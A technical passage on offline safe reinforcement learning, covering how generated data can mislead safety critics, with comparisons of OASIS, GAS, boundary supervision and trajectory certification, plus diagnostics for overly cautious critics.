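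The critics in FISOR and PROCO estimate the risk of the least risky action, so a false safe label can do more damage than a false collision. A false collision stops spreading to earlier states at the first state with a safer alternative. But if one generated transition falsely shows that swerving 8 m from the obstacle avoids a collision, the lowest estimated risk at that state drops, and earlier states that lead there can look safe too. The effect is smaller in practice because these critics learn a value near the minimum rather than the minimum itself.

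Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe a related problem. A learned model may predict a next state that is unreachable or very rare. The critic has hardly trained on such a state, so its value estimate there is arbitrary, and training then moves the value of a real state toward this "hallucinated" value. They compared four versions of Dyna, which simulated forward or backward and updated values over one step or several. Only the version that simulated backward over several steps always bootstrapped from real states. They report that this version coped with an imperfect model in an environment designed to expose the problem, where the others failed, and that the same pattern held in three standard environments.

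For a safety critic, the programmer can avoid part of this problem by setting the value of the next state to 1 whenever the cost function marks it as a violation. Then only generated transitions that end without a violation can introduce hallucinated values. Simulating backward from real violations would also help, but only if the data contains some. The backward predictions also depend on the behavior policy, so if most drivers who crashed had braked too late, the model will mostly generate late braking.

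A direct classifier instead learns from fixed labels, such as "violation within 20 steps". A false label can affect predictions for similar states, but it never becomes part of the target for an earlier state. However, a false collision at the end of a generated trajectory mislabels the 20 steps before it.

A single generated transition provides a label for only one step, which is a drawback because the critic has to predict failures further in the future. Srinivasan and colleagues chose bootstrapping for this reason. A classifier trained only on recordings can still be a useful check if the recordings contain some violations. The programmer can check the labels of nearby generated samples where the classifier predicts a low risk and the bootstrapped critic predicts a high one.

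### OASIS and its successors

Several methods for offline safe learning change the composition of the entire training set. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) is designed to train safe policies from "tempting" data, in which most trajectories earn a high reward but exceed the cost limit. Offline algorithms usually keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, so such data lead to an unsafe policy. Reweighting trajectories worked when the data covered all kinds of behavior, but it did not work well with tempting data because it cannot add missing trajectories.

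OASIS therefore generates new data:

1. Choose a recorded state, a target reward and a target cost within the limit.
2. Use a diffusion model to turn random noise into a sequence of 32 states that begins with the chosen one.
3. Infer the action between each state and the next with another network.
4. Predict the reward and cost of each step with two more networks.
5. Train a policy on the generated data with BCQ-Lag, an existing offline algorithm that penalizes cost.

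The table compares BCQ-Lag on the tempting data and on the OASIS data. A cost of 1 equals the limit, and rewards are relative to the highest in the dataset.

| Task | Cost, tempting data | Cost, OASIS data | Reward, tempting data | Reward, OASIS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1.96 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| CarRun | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DroneRun | 5.19 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| BallCircle | 2.62 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
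| CarCircle | 3.25 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| DroneCircle | 3.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The policy stayed within the limit in all six tasks but earned less reward in each, and very little in DroneRun. With a simpler generator that barely responded to the targets, it exceeded the limit in five of the six. In BallCircle, generated data amounting to less than 2% of the original dataset was enough to train a good policy.

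OASIS makes violations rarer, but training a safety critic requires more of them. A programmer could request high-cost data instead, provided that the cost-labeling network has learned from real violations, which are plentiful in tempting data.

Later methods use existing trajectories. GAS selects the transitions with the highest rewards at each cost level and mixes them with the original data. With limits of 10% to 30% of the maximum cost, it was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit in all 12 tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the costs of all safe trajectories to one common boundary so a policy can learn from all of them. If that boundary were 10, trajectories with costs of 3 and 7 would both count as 10. Like the new reward targets in the Constrained Decision Transformer, these costs are meant for a policy and should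 not be used to train a critic.

Haroon and Fleming score whole trajectories for safety with a network trained on comparisons of short clips, then select those with the highest scores and test how many are unsafe. The test uses 200 randomly chosen trajectories labeled by whether each exceeded the cost limit. They start with the top 15% of scores, which contain about 30 of the labeled trajectories. If at most four of these are unsafe, they certify that no more than 25% of the selection is unsafe. The procedure wrongly certifies a selection at most 10% of the time. They then test larger selections until one fails.

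Policies that imitated the selected trajectories were safe in 12 of 15 tasks, though the test certified the selection in only four. In the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's cost was 58.9, above the limit of 20. A training set with few unsafe trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee a safe policy. For a safety critic, a bound on the share of false labels would be more useful. The same kind of test could provide one if a simulator checked a random sample of the generated data.

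Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting individual transitions, as many offline methods do. The resulting policies were often unsafe, even when the weights came from the true costs. In one task the cost reached 235, when the limit was 20. They explain that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and weighting transitions individually breaks up that sequence. This is a problem for policies that imitate the weighted actions, and isn't an argument against using weights to correct a critic's probabilities.

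### Signs of too much generated data

When generated data make the critic worse, the easiest sign to measure is usually that it rejects more harmless actions. The programmer runs the critic on held-out recordings of normal operation and measures the share of harmless actions it would reject at the chosen threshold. If this share rises with each batch of generated data and the critic detects no additional real violations, the added data are doing harm.

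Reward may also fall even when the cost is already far below the limit. In the GAS experiments, FISOR had an average reward of 0.36 and a cost of 0.03 times the limit across eight tasks, under both tight and loose limits. GAS's reward rose from 0.66 under the tight limits to 0.86 under the loose ones. FISOR's result is expected because it is designed to avoid all violations. But if a method that is supposed to use its cost limit behaves this way, its critic probably overestimates the risk.

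The most serious sign is that the risk estimates no longer match the real data. Among 10,000 held-out steps with a predicted risk of 0.23%, there should be 23 violations, give or take five. If there are none, or a hundred, the estimates are wrong for those steps. The programmer can also retrain the critic without the real violations, and if its predictions near them hardly change, the generated data have outweighed them. Removing one kind of generated data at a time then shows which operation is responsible, if the programmer recorded where each sample came from.
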